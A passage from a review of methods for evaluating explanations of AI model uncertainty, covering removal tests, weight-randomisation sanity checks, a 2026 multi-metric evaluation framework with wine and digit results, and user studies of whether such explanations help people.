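Redundant observations are another difficulty. If ten successive readings all show which side the pedestrian has chosen, the first nine removals may change nothing, even though the ranking is correct. The replacements can also create uncertainty, as in the earlier example of a history made by joining two records.

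Some researchers track the prediction's accuracy instead. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) tested a method called egRUE, which measures how badly a network reconstructs a patient's data from its own compressed version of them. A feature's share of the uncertainty is its reconstruction error multiplied by its importance to the prediction. They removed the features with the largest shares and retrained the model after each removal. On colorectal cancer data, the retrained models stayed more accurate than when the features were ranked by reconstruction error alone. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that egRUE finds the truly uncertain features, but a ranking that put useless features first would also keep accuracy high.

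Other researchers expect accuracy to fall. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues report in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) that Iversen and colleagues looked for a clear drop in predictive performance after disturbing the relevant features. Both expectations can make sense. A badly measured feature adds uncertainty and may be worth removing, while a feature that shows how noisy the outcome will be helps a probabilistic model. Researchers therefore have to decide what effect an important feature should have before they can use the result to judge a method.

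### Randomising the model

An explanation may look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this: replace the model's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compare the explanations before and after. For the linear model

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

a gradient explanation consists of the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, so it changes whenever they do. An explanation that stays the same after randomisation can't be describing what the model learned.

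Randomising the model's weights would be a useful check on entropy saliency. A network with random weights may still change its output abruptly when its input does, so its saliency could peak at a nod simply because the nod is a sudden movement. Raman and colleagues did not report such a control. If randomising the weights removed the peak, that would strengthen the evidence that their trained model had learned what a nod means.

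A failed check is harder to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. It cites earlier findings that the same method can do well or badly depending on the task and the network.

A variant of the test trains a second model on shuffled outcomes. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) applies it to the uncertainty of the explanation itself, and predicts that this uncertainty will be higher than for a model trained on the real outcomes. Entropy attributions should instead be close to zero, because a model that can learn nothing from its inputs and doesn't memorise the training data should output roughly the same distribution for every input.

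### The 2026 evaluation framework

Published studies have used such different tests that their results are hard to compare. In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues proposed a common set, based on Co-12, a list of twelve desirable properties of explanations. They adapted four to uncertainty attributions. Correctness means the attribution reflects how the model arrives at its uncertainty, and consistency means repeated runs agree. Continuity means similar inputs receive similar explanations, and compactness means the explanation concentrates on a few inputs. They left out the other eight because they need users, depend on the application or are hard to define for uncertainty.

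They added a fifth property, conveyance, which means that uncertainty from a known source shows up in the attributions. Eight metrics measure the five properties:

- **Feature flipping** (correctness) is the removal test, scored by the area under the curve of uncertainty as the inputs disappear.
- **Repeatability** (consistency) compares explanations of the same input from different random seeds. One version uses cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of scores, and another uses Spearman correlation, which compares only their order.
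- **Relative input stability** (continuity) is the largest relative change in the explanation divided by the relative change in the input. It considers only disturbed inputs for which the uncertainty stays almost the same.
- **Complexity** (compactness) is the entropy of the attributions after scaling them to add up to 1. It is zero if one input gets everything.
- **Relative rank improvement** (conveyance) measures how far an input rises in the ranking when the researcher gives it an extreme value.
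- **Uncertainty conveyance similarity** (conveyance) compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of how randomness inside the network should affect them. It also has a cosine and a Spearman version.

Schiller and colleagues tested attributions of the variance between repeated predictions, using the single-input terms from Bley and colleagues' method. They obtained the repeated predictions by randomly switching off neurons (dropout) or connections (dropconnect). They combined each technique with several attribution methods on wine quality scores with 11 inputs and on images of handwritten digits. They used 100 test records from each of five splits of the data.

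The wine experiment included two methods that should do badly. Sampled Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, both rely on random sampling. Their sampling noise makes explanations vary, and the method of Bley and colleagues would mistake that variation for model uncertainty. A good metric should therefore rank them below the other three methods: LRP, integrated gradients, and the product of input and gradient. These are some of the wine results with dropconnect:

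| Metric | Better | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Lower | 0.891 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | Higher | 0.988 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Repeatability (Spearman) | Higher | 0.975 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
| Relative input stability | Lower | 35.3 | 4.9 | 172.8 |
| Complexity | Lower | 1.624 | 2.375 | 2.357 |
| Relative rank improvement | Higher | 0.695 | −0.501 | −2.011 |
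| Conveyance similarity (cosine) | Higher | 0.994 | 0.622 | 0.729 |
| Conveyance similarity (Spearman) | Higher | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.119 |

Both sampling methods scored worse than the other three methods on seven of the eight metrics, although the difference on feature flipping was small. Sampled Shapley values scored best of all five methods on relative input stability.

The sampled Shapley attributions had a complexity score close to the maximum for 11 inputs, which is ln 11, or 2.398, so they were spread almost evenly. Two nearly even sets of scores always have a high cosine similarity, even if the order of the inputs is random. This is why cosine repeatability was 0.961 while Spearman repeatability was close to zero. A method that always gave every input the same score would be perfectly repeatable and stable, but its explanations would be useless.

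Negative rank improvements also need care. The metric is

$$\frac{\text{old rank} - \text{new rank}}{\text{old rank}} .$$

An input that rises from fifth place to first scores 0.8, but one that falls from first to fifth scores −4. If the ranks before and after were random, the average score with 11 inputs would be −0.65. The Shapley score of −0.501 is close to this, and LIME did worse than random rankings would. The scores for the digit images were all between −0.44 and −0.14. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the disturbed pixels became less important, but the average can be negative even if most of them did not.

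Results also varied between datasets. On the digit images, every method was almost perfectly repeatable and stable, so those metrics could hardly distinguish between methods. Dropconnect had better (lower) feature flipping scores than dropout, about 0.50 against 0.75. But Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer and dropout to all the linear layers, so the difference may not come from the techniques themselves.

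They then tested how consistently each metric ranked the attribution methods from one record to another, with 1 meaning the same order every time. Feature flipping scored 0.845 on the wine data but 0.261 on the digits, and relative rank improvement fell from 0.618 on the wine data to 0.025 on the digits. The two versions of conveyance similarity were the most consistent, scoring 0.79 to 0.86 on both datasets. Relative input stability scored 0.136 on the wine data, where a few extreme values dominated its average.

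The two kinds of conveyance metric were almost uncorrelated on the wine data (−0.11 to 0.09). Schiller and colleagues argue that they capture different aspects of conveyance, and conclude that no single metric is enough. The evidence supports the conclusion, but the low correlations could also mean that one of the metrics doesn't measure conveyance well. Conveyance similarity measures agreement with an approximation that may be inaccurate, particularly for dropout.

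The study covers one family of attribution methods and includes no time series. Some of its metrics would transfer easily to forecasts. Repeatability, for example, could show whether a saliency curve computed from sampled futures keeps its peaks when the model draws new samples.

### Whether the explanations help people

Good scores on such metrics don't guarantee that people will find an explanation useful. Many methods search for the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, on the assumption that people prefer small changes. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that this assumption matched people's preferences in only 64% of cases. The study tested explanations of predictions rather than uncertainty, but CLUE also relies on distance when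 it searches for a more certain input.

CLUE's user study, described earlier, tested whether people could anticipate a model's uncertainty. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test with 180 online workers. Half worked with predictions of income and half with predictions of whether employees would leave their company. The confidence score was the difference between the probabilities of the two possible answers.

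Le and colleagues divided each half into three groups of 30. One group saw alternative cases in a table. For example, the model's confidence that a service worker earned less than $50,000 was 57.8%, but it would have been 30.1% if the same person had been a manager. Another group saw a graph of how confidence changed with one feature, and a control group saw no explanation. Everyone answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "not enough information" scored zero.

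Both kinds of explanation improved the scores and increased trust in the model, with *p* below 0.005 in each experiment. The table and the graph did not differ significantly in how well people understood the model. People trusted the graph more and were more satisfied with it in the income experiment, but not in the other.

The control group saw the model's predictions without confidence scores, which both kinds of explanation included. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing examples of the model's confidence rather than from the explanations themselves. The study also did not test whether people trusted the model more when it was right, so higher trust does not by itself show a benefit.

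The written answers showed some typical misreadings. When numbers stood for categories such as job levels, many people assumed that the model's confidence rose steadily with the number. In the employee experiment, this assumption accounted for 39 of 41 wrong answers about categories with the table and 21 of 27 with the graph. Others relied on the nearest example and missed the trend. One person, choosing between daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, picked 247 because it was closest to an example at 400, although the model's confidence was highest at low rates.

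Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts to judge nine blood cell classifications. The experts first saw the model's prediction and its uncertainty score, then the explanation of the uncertainty. Before seeing the explanation, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanation tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores.

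The explanations had mixed effects when a prediction was wrong but had a low uncertainty score. In four responses, experts became more confident in the wrong prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts. An explanation that includes a sensible source of uncertainty can thus make a model seem trustworthy even when the model's prediction is wrong. The study is too small to show how often this happens, and no group re-examined the images without an explanation.

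*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger controlled experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty and two pieces of evidence. The certainty came from the entropy of the model's choice between "true" and "false". One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, another an explanation of the verdict, and a third only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

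| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the explanations did not affect people's confidence or trust. Because every group saw the certainty score, this study tests what an explanation adds to a score better than Le and colleagues' study does. However, Warren and colleagues designed it to detect medium-sized effects, so a small benefit remains possible. People in all groups also used the evidence more than the certainty score, which may have made the explanations less necessary.

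People rated an explanation of the uncertainty as more helpful than the restatement, but it did not measurably change their decisions. Some found it confusing. One explanation listed three passages, one that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) had people rate similar explanations for helpfulness, coverage, repetition and consistency. Such ratings can help improve the writing, but they can't show whether the passages named in an explanation caused the uncertainty.

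People may also misread the uncertainty itself. In the study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026), expert users often looked at the highest or lowest point of a prediction interval instead of its width. Adding the intervals also made them less confident in their decisions, which may be appropriate if a forecast is uncertain. But people who don't read the width as uncertainty would probably also misunderstand an explanation of what made the interval wide.
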